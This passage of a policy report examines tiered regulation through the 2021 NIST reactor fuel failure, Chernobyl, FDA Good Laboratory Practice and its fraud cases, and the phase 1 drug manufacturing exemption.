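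Cameras later showed the element tilted and sitting three or four inches too high, where little or no water could flow through it. The metal cladding had exceeded its safety limit of 450 degrees Celsius, and melted material had hardened around the element's lower end.

Six workers had radioactive contamination on them and went home the same day after it was cleaned off. Their doses were well below the legal limits. Government modellers calculated that the highest dose to anyone at the site boundary, 400 metres away, was 0.008 millirem, which the average American receives about every seven minutes.

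Radiation levels were much higher inside, where some spots on the cooling pipes gave off at least 250 rem an hour. A worker next to one would have reached the annual limit of 5 rem in little more than a minute. NIST locked the room that contained those spots.

### How the checks decayed

NIST told the NRC in its *Report of NCNR declaration of Alert* (2021), written within two weeks of the accident at its research reactor, that it had not violated any technical specification. Two weeks later, NIST reported that the fuel had exceeded its temperature limit. The NRC eventually listed seven apparent violations.

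NIST's own investigators identified seven root causes, including poor training, inadequate tools, unenforced procedures and what NIST called "a culture of complacency". Experienced staff had left, and the American Institute of Physics reported that the pandemic had given trainees fewer chances to practise refuelling.

An old version of the written procedure gave step-by-step instructions for moving fuel to and from every position in the core, but the versions after 2006 left out much of that detail. Under the version in force in 2021, operators were supposed to line up the tool with a mark on a plate, but the plate had no such mark. Many operators didn't use the procedure because their supervisors expected them to know the job from memory.

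NIST also replaced its refuelling tools between 2016 and 2020. The new tools had slightly different dimensions, so the height check could no longer distinguish a fully latched element from a partly latched one. The technical specifications listed this check as an acceptable way to confirm that the fuel was locked in place. The NRC concluded that section 50.59, which governs the changes owners may make without permission, required NIST to request an amendment to the specifications before using the new tools. Owners can apply that rule only when they recognise that they are making a change, and a replacement tool is easy to overlook.

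The operators had one last chance to notice the problem during the startup, when the power reading fluctuated by about 5 percent, compared with a normal 0.8 to 1.2 percent. Loose elements had caused similar fluctuations before. The startup procedure called for operators to watch for abnormal fluctuations but did not define "abnormal" or explain what might cause them.

The reactor had had many loose elements before. NIST's technical investigators discussed two, from 1981 and 1993, but the NRC's inspectors learned of others from 1984, 1986, 2003, 2004, 2008 and 2009. NIST had kept few or no records of them. In 2012 a visiting IAEA team recommended that NIST create a corrective action programme, a formal system for recording problems and making sure someone fixes them. Auditors were still recommending one in March 2019, and that October they also found complacency.

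The NRC requires such a programme at power plants but not at testing facilities. Its inspectors found that the lack of an effective programme was a significant cause of the accident, so in this case the lighter rules did do harm. The inspectors also criticised NIST's leaders for doing too little to preserve the knowledge of experienced staff who they knew would soon retire.

### What inspectors looked at

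The NRC inspected the reactor every year and reported no problems with how NIST handled fuel. The NRC Office of the Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, examined those inspections in its *Special Inquiry into the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight* (2023). It found that no inspector had watched operators check the latches in the five years before the accident. Inspectors relied mostly on records, but they either missed or did not pursue four reports of partly latched elements in the fuel logs for 2016 to 2020. They also described the outside auditors' reports as useful but did not follow up the warnings about complacency and training.

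The NRC's guidance allotted four hours a year to inspecting fuel movement, but a single refuelling at NIST takes about 12 hours. An agency official told the watchdog that the procedure had seemed reasonable on paper, and that inspectors could have discovered the missing mark only by watching the work or talking to the people doing it. From 2016 to 2020 the agency averaged four qualified inspectors for about 30 reactors. It had last substantially revised its safety inspection programme for those reactors in 2004.

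The watchdog found similar problems at two smaller reactors, which the NRC inspected every two years. At one, owned by the California company Aerotest, some fuel elements had been stuck in the core since the 1990s, which can be a sign of swelling or other damage. The NRC began tracking the problem in 2005 and closed the matter in 2007, after Aerotest described a plan to replace the fuel but before it had done so. Aerotest stopped running the reactor in 2010, and inspections later found 22 damaged elements.

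The other reactor was at the University of Texas at Austin, which ran it for nine months with two fuel elements clad in aluminium instead of stainless steel. Aluminium cladding needs a lower temperature limit. In 2008 and again in 2010, the university had asked the NRC for permission to use such fuel, but it withdrew each request before the NRC had acted on it. In 2022 the university discovered and reported the mistake, which had not damaged any fuel.

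### The order and the restart

On 1 August 2022 the NRC issued a legally binding order, negotiated with NIST, but imposed no fine and issued no formal notice of violation. *NIST gets confirmatory order 18 months after research reactor fuel failure* (2022), in the trade magazine *Nuclear News*, lists NIST's commitments, which included better fuel-handling training, emergency procedures and corrective action. The order also required an assessment of the reactor's safety culture and a panel to monitor it. NIST separately began using a camera inside the vessel to check the latches.

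The NRC authorised a restart on 9 March 2023, and NIST began low-power testing that month. But fuel debris remained, according to NIST (2026), and the reactor's director chose to clean the system a second time. The reactor started up in August 2026, five and a half years after the accident. *NIST neutron source restarts after prolonged closure* (Feder, 2026) reported in early September that the reactor was still working up to 20 megawatts and that the centre planned to readmit outside researchers in late November. About 3,000 a year had used it before the shutdown. The cleanup and related work cost tens of millions of dollars.

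In 2022 the NRC's inspectors doubted that NIST had enough resources to keep up its new training and procedures while returning to its old operating schedule. That concern remains. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the National Institute of Standards and Technology Center* recommended extra money to staff the reactor fully, but the president's proposed 2027 budget would give the centre less than it received before the shutdown.

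### Light rules and light inspection

The NRC's *Event at the National Institute of Standards and Technology* emphasises that the safety systems worked during the accident and that doses outside NIST's property were a tiny fraction of the legal limit. A senior NRC executive told the watchdog that research reactors pose much less risk than power reactors, which could justify inspecting them less often, but the executive also expected inspectors to be present when operators moved fuel.

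The small release supports the case for a lighter tier. NIST's safety analysis had assumed that one fuel element would melt completely, and the building was designed to filter what escaped. Operators skipped a required check and several safeguards failed, but people outside the site received almost no radiation. Regulators can't count on such a large safety margin at a power reactor.

The accident could have been worse. NIST later examined the core and found three more elements that operators had not fully latched in January. They stayed in position, but if they had also come loose, more elements might have melted than the one assumed in NIST's safety analysis. Assuming a single failure is less reliable when the same poorly trained people check every latch in the same wrong way.

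Inspecting NIST more often would not necessarily have prevented the accident. The NRC met its inspection schedule, and more visits spent reading the same logbooks might have missed the same problems. An inspector who watched one evening of latch checks would have had a much better chance of finding them. A regulator could exempt research reactors from the mandatory hearing and the renewal paperwork and still send someone to watch the few jobs that could melt fuel.

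Heavier oversight has failed too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio, where the NRC had inspectors based, discovered that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

### Highly enriched fuel

A reactor's power in megawatts roughly indicates how much radioactive material an accident could release, but not whether someone could make a bomb from its fuel. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction most easily. Conventional power reactors mostly use fuel enriched to 3–5 percent. Regulators call uranium highly enriched at 20 percent or more, and weapons designers generally want about 90 percent.

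Many early research reactors used highly enriched fuel because it lets a small core produce a strong supply of neutrons. Purdue University in Indiana had such fuel until 2007 in a reactor of only 1 kilowatt. Low power can make theft easier, because fuel from a tiny reactor may be safe enough to handle, while fuel that has run for years at high power is so radioactive that it would injure anyone who tried to carry it away.

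A reactor can therefore belong in the lightest tier for accidents and in a much stricter one for security. The NRC's security rules take account of the quantity and enrichment of the uranium, but they also have to address sabotage, in which an attacker deliberately causes a radioactive release.

In a 2008 review, *Nuclear Security: Action May Be Needed to Reassess the Security of NRC-Licensed Research Reactors*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned how the NRC had assessed the risk of sabotage. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC had concluded that a terrorist attack on these reactors would have limited consequences. GAO objected that the NRC had assumed certain methods of attack without fully considering more damaging ones, and had assumed that an attack would damage only a small part of the core. Experts at Idaho National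 Laboratory thought that more of the core could be damaged. GAO recommended that the NRC redo the assessment with a wider range of outcomes and then reconsider its security and emergency requirements.

The NRC disagreed with GAO and defended its assessment and the existing security measures. Outsiders can't easily settle this dispute because the details of the attack scenarios are secret. But GAO's argument applies to any tier based on a worst-case calculation, because an accident analysis can leave out combinations of failures that are very unlikely to happen by chance but that an attacker may arrange.

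Replacing highly enriched fuel with low-enriched fuel removes the bomb risk regardless of security. Since 1986 the NRC has required research reactors to make this switch once suitable fuel and federal money are available. The University of Wisconsin converted its reactor in 2009, and by then the American university reactors that could run on existing types of low-enriched fuel had switched. The reactors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Missouri and NIST have compact, powerful cores and need a denser fuel, which has taken much longer to develop. Until they convert, these three reactors, which are among the most powerful research reactors in the country, will use fuel that a bomb-maker would want. Conversion does little to reduce the risk from sabotage, because low-enriched fuel also becomes radioactive in use.

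### The Chernobyl test

The worst accident in the history of nuclear power happened during an experiment on a reactor that supplied electricity to the grid. On 26 April 1986, engineers at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing a turbine at reactor 4, which had a full thermal power of 3,200 megawatts. If the plant lost its outside electricity, the backup diesel generators would need about a minute to take over the cooling pumps. The engineers hoped that the turbine, still spinning after its steam supply stopped, could power some of the pumps in the meantime.

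The test was planned for a reactor power of 700 to 1,000 megawatts. A grid controller in Kyiv, who needed the electricity, delayed it by about nine hours, so the night shift had to run it. The power then fell almost to zero. The operators pulled out most of the control rods but could raise the power only to about 200 megawatts, and they ran the test anyway.

At such low power the reactor was dangerously unstable. In this Soviet design, extra steam in the cooling channels increased reactivity, which raised the power and produced more steam. The pumps connected to the turbine slowed as it ran down. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods began to enter the core, but their graphite sections displaced water in its lower part, which briefly added reactivity instead of removing it. The power surged within seconds and explosions destroyed the reactor.

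*The Chernobyl Accident: Updating of INSAG-1* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, is the revised account by the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group. The group's first report, in 1986, had put most of the blame on the operators. INSAG-7 put much more on the reactor's design, but also criticised the preparation of the test and the operators' decision to improvise when conditions no longer matched the plan.

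In a report included in INSAG-7, a Soviet commission examined how the Chernobyl plant had classified the test. Staff had treated it as an electrical test of a turbine generator, although it affected the pumps that cooled the reactor and the plan required them to disable the emergency cooling system. The rules didn't require the plant's managers to get approval from the reactor's designers or the nuclear regulator for such a test, and they didn't get it. The commission thought they should have classified it as a test of the whole reactor unit and had those organisations review it.

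A review might not have prevented the explosion. The designers already knew that inserting the rods could briefly add reactivity, because tests at another Soviet plant had shown it in 1983, and they had done little about it. The operators also departed from the plan, so a reviewer could have approved a reasonably safe test at 700 megawatts and had no say in what they did at 200. Still, reviewers who knew how the reactor behaved at low power would have had reason to add an instruction to stop if the power fell below the planned range. The plant's electrical specialists had much less reason to think of it. INSAG-7 concludes that disabling the emergency cooling probably did not affect the outcome, but managers allowed it for the sake of a turbine test, which shows how little they thought about the reactor.

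The NIST and Chernobyl accidents call for different precautions. Everyone at NIST understood that loose fuel was a nuclear safety problem, and the licence required a check for it, but the staff had stopped doing the check properly and nobody from outside was watching. At Chernobyl, the managers never sent the test to the people responsible for nuclear safety, so even a diligent regulator would have had nothing to review. The test would have gone to the reactor's designers and the regulator if the managers had classified it by the equipment it affected instead of by its purpose, which was to answer a question about a generator.

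## Where exploratory drug research ends and Good Laboratory Practice begins

FDA sorts experiments by purpose, as the managers at Chernobyl did. Its Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rule covers safety studies meant for an application to the agency. According to eCFR's *§ 58.1 Scope*, the application can be for permission to do research or permission to sell. The rule therefore covers the safety studies in an investigational new drug application (IND), along with studies of food additives, medical devices and several other products.

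Sorting studies by purpose is less risky here because a safety study doesn't endanger the public while it is going on. A careless rat study hurts people only if FDA relies on the results and lets a toxic drug into a trial. GLP is meant to keep the evidence reliable, and other laws protect the people and animals in the laboratory.

### What counts as exploratory

Under FDA's *Definitions*, GLP covers laboratory safety experiments on animals, plants, microorganisms or parts of them. It excludes basic exploratory studies, studies in people, field trials in animals, and tests of a substance's physical or chemical characteristics.

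Suppose a chemist makes 200 variants of a painkiller. Her colleagues measure how well each one dissolves and how tightly it binds to its target, then try the best five on mice. None of this falls under GLP. Next they give the best compound to a few rats at rising doses to choose doses for further study. Companies usually do this outside GLP too. GLP does apply to the 28-day rat study the company then plans for its IND, even if the same technicians do the work.

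The type of institution doesn't affect whether Good Laboratory Practice applies either. FDA's *HealthPartners Neuroscience Center Research and Innovation* (2026) is a warning letter to a research centre that was the testing facility for two laboratory studies of an investigational drug.

A company has to decide before a study begins whether it will follow GLP, because nobody can go back and observe the experiment after the animals are dead. If the company wrongly decides against GLP, it can still send FDA the results, but it has to disclose that the study did not follow GLP and explain why, and the agency may discount the results.

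This gives the GLP boundary an advantage over the cost test for reactors. A reactor owner saves money by staying in the lighter class, so the NRC has to care how the owner keeps its accounts. A drug company gains little from calling a safety study exploratory when it needs FDA to accept the study. The advantage disappears if a company never plans to apply to FDA. Some sellers, for example, market unapproved drugs as research chemicals, and FDA then has to work out what use they intend.

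### What discovery research still has to obey

*Regulations and Guidance on Good Laboratory Practice and Nonclinical Research* (2023) collects the GLP rule, OSHA's laboratory chemicals standard and the Animal Welfare Act. A discovery laboratory need not follow the GLP rule, but it must follow the other two. It also needs a licence if it uses radioactive tracers, and a federal registration if it works with controlled drugs such as opioids.

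The Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice bred for research, which are most of the mammals in laboratories. Institutions that take federal health research money must follow a separate policy that covers all vertebrates. A private company that pays for its own mouse experiments may therefore have no federal animal welfare duties towards those mice, though many companies follow similar standards voluntarily.

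Most of these laws apply because of what is in the laboratory, whatever the scientist plans to do with the results. An AI rule modelled on GLP could make developers keep trustworthy records of the evaluations they submit to a regulator, but it would not protect against an evaluation that is dangerous to run.

### What the exemption costs

Exploratory research has a reliability problem. Scientists at drug companies have complained publicly that they often can't repeat findings from academic papers. The usual explanations are that studies use too few animals, that researchers know which animals got the drug when they measure the results, and that they publish the experiments that worked but not the others.

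An unrepeatable finding mostly hurts whoever builds on it. A company may spend years and millions of dollars on a drug for a target that turns out not to matter. Patients can lose out too, by volunteering for trials of drugs that had no chance of working. But an unrepeatable mouse experiment doesn't by itself expose anyone to a toxic drug, because the company still has to do GLP safety studies before the first human dose.

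A failure to repeat exploratory findings also isn't evidence for or against GLP. Most of those experiments test whether a compound or a target does something useful, while GLP governs experiments on safety. To learn what GLP adds, someone would have to compare the same kind of study done with and without it. GLP would probably help with some of the causes of these failures, since it requires a written plan and the retention of all the data, but it wouldn't fix a sample as small as six mice.

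### Industrial Bio-Test and the 1978 rule

FDA wrote the GLP rule after finding that it could not trust the safety studies it was receiving. The most notorious offender was Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. Rosner and Markowitz put its output at about 22,000 toxicology studies, or 35 to 40 percent of all tests in the country's private laboratories, in *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It*.

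Manufacturers paid IBT to test their products and submitted its reports to the government. In 1976 an FDA pathologist, Adrian Gross, became suspicious of an IBT study of the arthritis drug naproxen. Investigators eventually found that staff had replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it and reported measurements that nobody could have taken. Some records listed animals as "TBD", short for "too badly decomposed" to examine.

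A grand jury indicted IBT's president and several other executives in 1981, and convictions followed in 1983. According to Rosner and Markowitz, one of those convicted was an employee of Monsanto, a chemical company whose products IBT had tested. The fraud also reached well beyond drugs. ENSSER, a European network of scientists critical of industry testing, says the safety of 15 percent of American pesticides came into question.

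IBT was an extreme case, but FDA found poor work elsewhere, including in the drug company G.D. Searle's own laboratories. FDA's *Part I Background* attributes the GLP rule to inspections in the 1970s, which showed that some safety studies had not followed acceptable practice. The agency issued the rule on 22 December 1978, more than two years before the IBT indictments, and it took effect the following June. In the months between, FDA held briefings on the rule in three cities. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979) records that an estimated 800 people attended and asked some 300 questions. They came from 149 sponsors' laboratories, 68 contract laboratories, 19 universities and 10 government laboratories.

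Other governments had the same problem, and a company selling in several countries might have had to repeat its animal studies for each one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, agreed on common GLP principles in 1981. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical under those principles and the OECD's test guidelines, the other members must accept the data. They don't have to accept the company's conclusions, so two governments can disagree about a product's safety based on the same rat study.

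### How a GLP study runs

The University of Georgia's *Quality Assurance* page reproduces the rule, under which the 28-day rat study would begin with a written protocol. The protocol must state the study's purpose, the number and strain of rats, each dose in milligrams per kilogram, the measurements, the statistical methods, and how the researchers will guard against bias. The sponsor approves the protocol and the study director signs it. The director can change it later, but must record, sign, and date each change and the reason for it.

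The study director is one named scientist with overall responsibility for the study, from the technical work to the interpretation of the results. The role goes to one person because a toxicology study involves many specialists, who could otherwise blame one another.

The laboratory also needs a quality assurance unit. The unit's staff for any study must be entirely separate from the people running it. They keep a list of every study, inspect each one while it is under way, and compare the final report with the original data. They also sign a statement for the report that gives the dates of their inspections. The unit works for the laboratory, though, and the laboratory's managers also want to keep their customers happy.

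FDA inspectors can look at most of a laboratory's records but have no routine right to see what problems the quality assurance unit found. That information would be very useful to FDA, but the unit's staff are likely to be franker if only their own managers will read the findings. FDA can still ask managers to certify that the unit is doing inspections and following up on them.

The rule also covers the drug itself, which it calls the test article. Someone must determine the identity, strength and purity of each batch and check that the drug doesn't break down during the study. If technicians mix it into the rats' food, they must test whether it is spread evenly, because rats that eat food with no drug in it will look healthy even if the drug is toxic. For studies longer than four weeks, the laboratory must also keep a sample of each batch, so a 28-day study is exempt from this requirement.

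The rule treats the first written observation as the real evidence. The University of Georgia text requires staff to record data promptly in ink and to date and sign each entry. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original readable and give a reason. Computer systems must identify who entered or changed data. The study director must sign a final report that describes anything that may have affected the quality of the data.

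The laboratory then moves the records and many of the specimens into an archive that only authorised people may enter. For a study that supports an IND, the rule generally requires it to keep them for five years after the company submits the results, which is surprisingly short for a rule about evidence. A drug can easily take longer than that to reach the market, so a laboratory could legally throw out the original records of an animal study before FDA decides whether to approve the drug, although companies have good reasons to keep them longer.

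PRIA's *FDA Requests Comments on Lab Study Info Collection Process* summarises a 2026 FDA estimate that 300 respondents spend about 1.3 million hours a year on this reporting and record-keeping, the equivalent of roughly two full-time employees each. It would be unreasonable to ask the same of a chemist who makes a new compound every few days and drops most of them by the end of the month.

### Inspection and disqualification

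A laboratory must let FDA inspectors in at reasonable times and let them copy records. If it refuses, FDA won't consider the study in support of an application, but the company must still submit the results if another law or regulation requires them. Otherwise, a company could hide alarming results from a rat study by persuading the laboratory to refuse inspection.

In serious cases, FDA can disqualify a laboratory after offering it a hearing. It must first find that the laboratory broke the rules, that this damaged the validity of its studies, and that milder measures such as warnings have not worked or probably won't. FDA can then review applications that relied on the laboratory, including approved ones, and presume that any study done there is unacceptable until the applicant shows otherwise.

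Disqualification is therefore a heavy penalty for the laboratory's customers too, which gives drug companies a reason to check the laboratories they hire. These checks are useful because FDA can't monitor every study.

### Copied results in 2025 and 2026

FDA's recent cases mostly involve laboratories that medical device companies hire to test materials, for example to find out whether a plastic irritates the skin of guinea pigs. The same GLP rule applies to these tests.

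In September 2024 FDA sent warning letters to two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link and SDWH, about poor oversight and animal care. It later concluded that both had copied results from other studies or otherwise created false or invalid data. The case against each included implausible records of weight gain, MedTech Dive reported. In May 2025 FDA announced that it would reject their data (Bloomberg Law, *FDA’s Device Center Rejects Data From Two Facilities in China*, 2025).

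FDA (2026) described a third case in a letter of 12 June to CCIC Huatongwei, a laboratory in Suzhou. Separate studies of different device components had identical tissue results. In one type of test, every mouse gained weight at every weighing, more consistently than real mice do. In one 13-week study, handwritten observation sheets for different weeks had the same pen strokes and signatures because someone had photocopied them.

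CCIC Huatongwei's defence was poor. The laboratory blamed a pathologist who had since resigned, and the study director said she had accepted the pathologist's results as given. FDA replied that she had signed the pathology records and that the rule made her responsible for the whole study. Some of the documents the laboratory sent in its defence came from SDWH, whose data FDA was already rejecting. FDA decided to reject all data from CCIC Huatongwei as well until it fixes the problems.

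Fraud occurred at the laboratory even though it had a protocol, a study director and a quality assurance unit. GLP gave FDA original records to examine and a named person to hold responsible. But it relies on people inside the laboratory to notice fraud, and they may be taking part in it. FDA noticed this fraud by comparing reports that the laboratory had written for different customers.

A device company sees only its own reports and can't easily make that comparison. Even so, FDA told companies in a notice of 25 June 2026 to verify all test results independently before submitting them (discussed in Lachman Consultants, *Data Integrity in Device Submissions*, 2026). The agency said that unreliable data from outside laboratories had increased and had left it unable to authorise some devices.

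Regulators don't always act together, either. Deccan Chronicle's *US FDA Issues Warning Letter to Palamur Biosciences Over 'Serious Violations'* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped accepting the Indian laboratory's studies in May 2024 because of concerns about falsified data. Canada's pesticide regulator did something similar a month later. FDA inspected the laboratory in January 2025 and sent its warning letter that December, 19 months after the EPA acted.

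### Good records of the wrong experiment

Fraud aside, ENSSER and several campaign groups object that GLP, as applied to pesticides, certifies records and not science. They think governments responded to IBT with a quality management system when they should have taken testing out of industry's hands.

The best-known dispute concerns bisphenol A, a chemical in some hard plastics and food can linings that weakly mimics the hormone oestrogen. In a 2008 draft assessment, FDA judged it safe at the levels people get from food. The agency relied mainly on two large, industry-funded GLP studies in rats and mice. It gave little weight to many smaller university studies that reported harm at low doses, and its outside advisers objected to this.

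Complying with GLP does not ensure that a study uses suitable animals. In 2009 John Peterson Myers, Frederick vom Saal and other scientists argued that the GLP studies were poorly suited to finding the harm in question. They said the rats came from a strain that responds weakly to oestrogen, and that the studies relied on old measures, such as organ weights, that could miss subtler changes in the brain or breast tissue.

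Rochelle Tyl, who led both GLP studies, defended them. They had far more animals than most of the university studies, covered a wide range of doses, and gave the chemical by mouth, which is how people take it in. Regulators could also go back to the original data. Defenders of GLP add that it was not designed to judge whether an experiment is good, which is the job of test guidelines and the scientists who review the application.

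The critics are right about what GLP can't do. Their argument is strongest against a regulator that treats GLP as a reason to ignore all other evidence, and much weaker against GLP itself. A university study with a better choice of rat would be more useful to a regulator if somebody had kept the original records.

FDA and the National Institutes of Health later tried to settle the matter with a shared experiment. FDA's laboratory ran a large GLP study, and university scientists examined animals from it with their own methods. In 2018 FDA concluded that the results supported its view that bisphenol A was safe in its authorised uses, but several of the university scientists thought the project had shown harm at the lowest dose.

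The two sides disagreed about whether an effect at a low dose is real if it doesn't also appear at higher doses, and this time differences between their animals could hardly explain the dispute. Toxicologists usually expect more of a poison to do more damage, while the critics think that hormones often don't work that way. Record-keeping can't resolve that disagreement. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its safe daily intake for bisphenol A by a factor of 20,000, relying largely on an academic study of immune cells in mice.

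### An old rule and new kinds of test

FDA has changed GLP only modestly since 1978. *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1987) reduced paperwork and amended the requirements for quality assurance and protocols, in the same year that FDA relaxed its rules for early human trials. In 2016 FDA proposed a bigger change, a complete quality system for laboratories. It estimated that this would cost $51.9 million a year but didn't have enough information to estimate the benefits. As of June 2026, the section on the scope of GLP still had its 1999 wording.

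The old definitions may soon be a bigger problem than the missing quality system. *FDA Releases Retrospective Report on Roadmap to Reduce Animal Testing* (Cobb, 2026) describes the agency's progress after a year of trying to reduce animal testing, including a database of the alternative methods it accepts. GLP can already be applied to cells in a dish because it covers parts of animals, but it is harder to apply to a computer model that predicts whether a compound will damage the liver. A model has no animals to inspect and no batch of drug to test for purity, and recording data in ink doesn't make it easier to check.

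## How drug manufacturing rules tighten from the first human dose to the market

Once a company has finished its GLP safety studies, it can file an IND to request permission to give the drug to people. From then on, FDA has to protect those people as well as the reliability of the evidence about the drug.

In the manufacturing part of the filing, which the industry calls chemistry, manufacturing and controls, the company describes what is in the drug, how it makes and tests the drug, and why it expects the drug to stay stable throughout the trial. FDA has told companies that how much detail it wants depends on the phase, the dosage form and the length of the study.

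A drug trial can begin 30 days after FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. A university, by contrast, can't start a new reactor until the NRC issues a licence, however long that takes. FDA's deadline protects companies from the kind of backlog that delayed reactor renewals for years, but if reviewers overlook a danger, the trial goes ahead by default.

Reviewers can put a trial on clinical hold if it looks too dangerous or if they don't have enough information to judge the risk, so leaving information out of the application doesn't help a company avoid a hold. An institutional review board, a committee at the hospital or research centre, must also approve the trial, and the volunteers must give informed consent.

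The 30-day wait applies only to the original IND. For phase 2, the company sends FDA the new trial plan and can start as soon as the review board approves, although FDA can still impose a hold at any time. The compulsory wait therefore comes before the smallest trial, when people know least about the drug, and there isn't another until the company applies to sell it.

### Studies at very small doses

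In 2006 FDA described a lighter route called the exploratory IND. Suppose a company has five similar compounds and wants to know which one reaches the brain. It can attach a radioactive tracer to each, give volunteers a dose far too small to act as a drug, and track it with a scanner. Because the dose is so small, FDA accepts fewer animal studies than for an ordinary phase 1 trial. The volunteers can't expect any medical benefit. To go further with one of the compounds, the company files an ordinary IND for it.

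FDA sorts these studies by size of hazard, much as the NRC now sorts reactors by accident dose. But a drug dose is small only relative to the dose that has an effect in people, which nobody has measured at this stage. The company has to estimate it from tests on animals and cultured cells, and the estimate can be badly wrong.

### What FDA exempted in 2008

FDA's detailed factory regulations for finished drugs, known as Part 211, date from 1978. FDA said then that they also applied to experimental drugs and that it was considering separate rules for drugs in research, but it never wrote them. For 30 years, a university laboratory making a few hundred capsules for a first human trial was therefore legally subject to the same regulations as a tablet factory.

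In January 2006 FDA tried to exempt most phase 1 drugs through a fast procedure meant for uncontroversial changes, writing in *Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulation and Investigational New Drugs* (2006) that it did not expect any significant objections. It received 14 comments, several of them significant objections, and withdrew the rule that May. It then issued the exemption through the ordinary procedure in July 2008.

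Phase 1 drugs exempt from the regulations are still subject to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which a drug is "adulterated" if its maker does not follow current good manufacturing practice. FDA can still put the trial on hold, terminate the IND, seize the drug or seek an injunction to stop production.

The statute doesn't explain what good practice is in a small laboratory, so FDA published advice alongside the rule. *CGMP for Phase 1 Investigational Drugs* (2008) summarizes good practice as written procedures, controlled equipment and surroundings, and accurate records. A laboratory should look for hazards before it starts, especially traces of materials from its recent work. It can avoid many of them by using disposable equipment, buying pre-sterilized vials, or renting time in a shared facility. If a company hires a contractor to make the drug, both are responsible for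 the result.

### Why one batch is hard to validate

To validate a process, a manufacturer usually makes several matching batches in a row, traditionally three. A factory that will make thousands of batches needs this evidence because most tests destroy the tablet, so it can't test every one. A company planning a phase 1 trial may need only one batch. If it had to validate its process, it would have to make perhaps three times as much drug as the trial requires, to prove that it can repeat a recipe it will probably change before phase 2.

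A company that makes only one batch can test samples from it. This works well for identity and strength if the ingredients are evenly mixed, but badly for microbes. Suppose one vial in a batch of 100 contains bacteria. A sterility test uses up each vial tested, so the company tests 20 and keeps 80 for the trial. The contaminated vial then has a four-in-five chance of going to the clinic. Keeping the process sterile is the only real protection, and FDA's 2008 advice has a separate section on sterile products.

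Other parts of the regulations are designed for large-scale production. FDA gave the examples of rotating the stock of containers and keeping packaging separate from production, which matter little when the whole output is small enough to fit on a shelf.

FDA expected the exemption to affect only about 425 of the average 1,410 INDs a year, because most INDs were for drugs it had already approved. Large companies would save about 32 hours of paperwork on each affected IND, or $220,800 a year in total. Chemical manufacturers and laboratories would spend $227,700 a year on writing procedures and training staff. By these figures, the exemption would cost industry about $7,000 a year more than it saved, though FDA left out the savings from testing fewer ingredients, which it thought could be substantial. Some of these laboratories had probably never followed the 1978 regulations, and they learned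 from the advice what the law had already required of them.

### A step that goes only one way

The exemption ends when the company makes the product available for a phase 2 or phase 3 trial, or when the drug is lawfully on the market. From then on, any batch it makes for a new phase 1 trial must also meet Part 211. Companies often go back to phase 1, for example to find out whether a drug is safe for people with weak kidneys. Such a trial may have only a dozen volunteers, fewer than the first one, but the full regulations still apply.

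FDA gave two reasons for ending the exemption at phase 2: the company has shown that it intends to expose more people, and it has learned by then how to make the drug under Part 211 and should use that knowledge. Which rules apply therefore depends on the product's history rather than the size of the trial, even though FDA used small numbers to justify the exemption. A company can't return to the lighter tier by running a smaller trial.

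Some commenters thought companies would make little use of the exemption. They reasoned that a company making its first batch doesn't know whether the drug will reach phase 2 and will want to use up the leftover stock if it does, so it might as well follow Part 211 from the start. FDA agreed that some companies would do so and said the choice was theirs. Companies that used the exemption could still use their phase 1 data to support later trials.

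Another commenter wanted requirements to rise gradually from phase 1 to approval, and in practice something like this happens. The active ingredient is made from bought-in materials through a series of chemical reactions, or steps, and more of these come under GMP as the drug gets closer to the market. In a first human trial, FDA typically sees "a minimal number of steps" under GMP, according to Paresma Patel, an FDA division director quoted in *FDA official clarifies cGMP expectations for investigational drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2024). FDA and the company have some room to decide where in the chain GMP begins, because the active ingredient was never under Part 211, only under the statute. Patel advised companies to discuss this with FDA before their main trials, usually at the end of phase 2.

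| Stage | Manufacturing rules | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory study | Statute only | IND with fewer animal studies, then a 30-day wait |
| First phase 1 trials | Statute only | Ordinary IND, then a 30-day wait |
| Phases 2 and 3, and later phase 1 trials of the same product | Part 211, with more controls as the process settles | Trial plan to FDA and approval by the review board |
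| Sale | Part 211 in full, with a validated process | FDA approval, often after a factory inspection |

The controls continue after approval. A company needs FDA's permission to make a major change to its manufacturing process, but it can make a minor one and mention it in its annual report. The company makes the first judgement about how serious a change is, as do the people who want to run an experiment at a reactor.

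This scheme fits drugs whose batches start small and grow, but it fits less well for products such as a cell therapy made separately for each patient, where the commercial batch is as small as the experimental one. FDA (2026) acknowledged in January that it had historically expected much the same manufacturing information for these products as for others, and published the flexibility it had been granting case by case. It has also proposed limiting the exemption for certain drugs designed for a single patient. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Limits GMP Exemption For 'N of 1' Investigational New Drugs* reports that only the first batch would qualify.

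### The objections to the exemption

Opponents of the 2008 rule argued that it would make volunteers less safe. FDA replied that the rule would add no risk, because the statute still applied and reviewers would still read the manufacturing section of every IND. One opponent wrote that the agency was relying on assumptions when it should have looked at data, such as reports of harm during phase 1 trials, and FDA cited its knowledge and experience in response.

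Good data would have been hard to get. When three of 30 volunteers develop a rash in a drug's first human trial, it is hard to tell whether the drug or a contaminant caused it, because nobody yet knows how the drug affects people.

Another commenter said that FDA didn't have the staff to monitor how companies made phase 1 drugs. FDA answered that the exemption would not affect its ability to do so, but gave no figures for inspectors or inspections. In the same document, while explaining its cost estimates, it said that it kept no database of the facilities making these drugs. Each IND names the facility, so FDA had the information, but it had not compiled it into a list that it could use to plan inspections.

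FDA pointed out that it usually imposes clinical holds during its review, before the trial starts and the drug can hurt anyone. That helps with risks that reviewers can see in the application, but not when a laboratory describes a careful process and then departs from it, as the operators at NIST departed from their written procedure for latching fuel.

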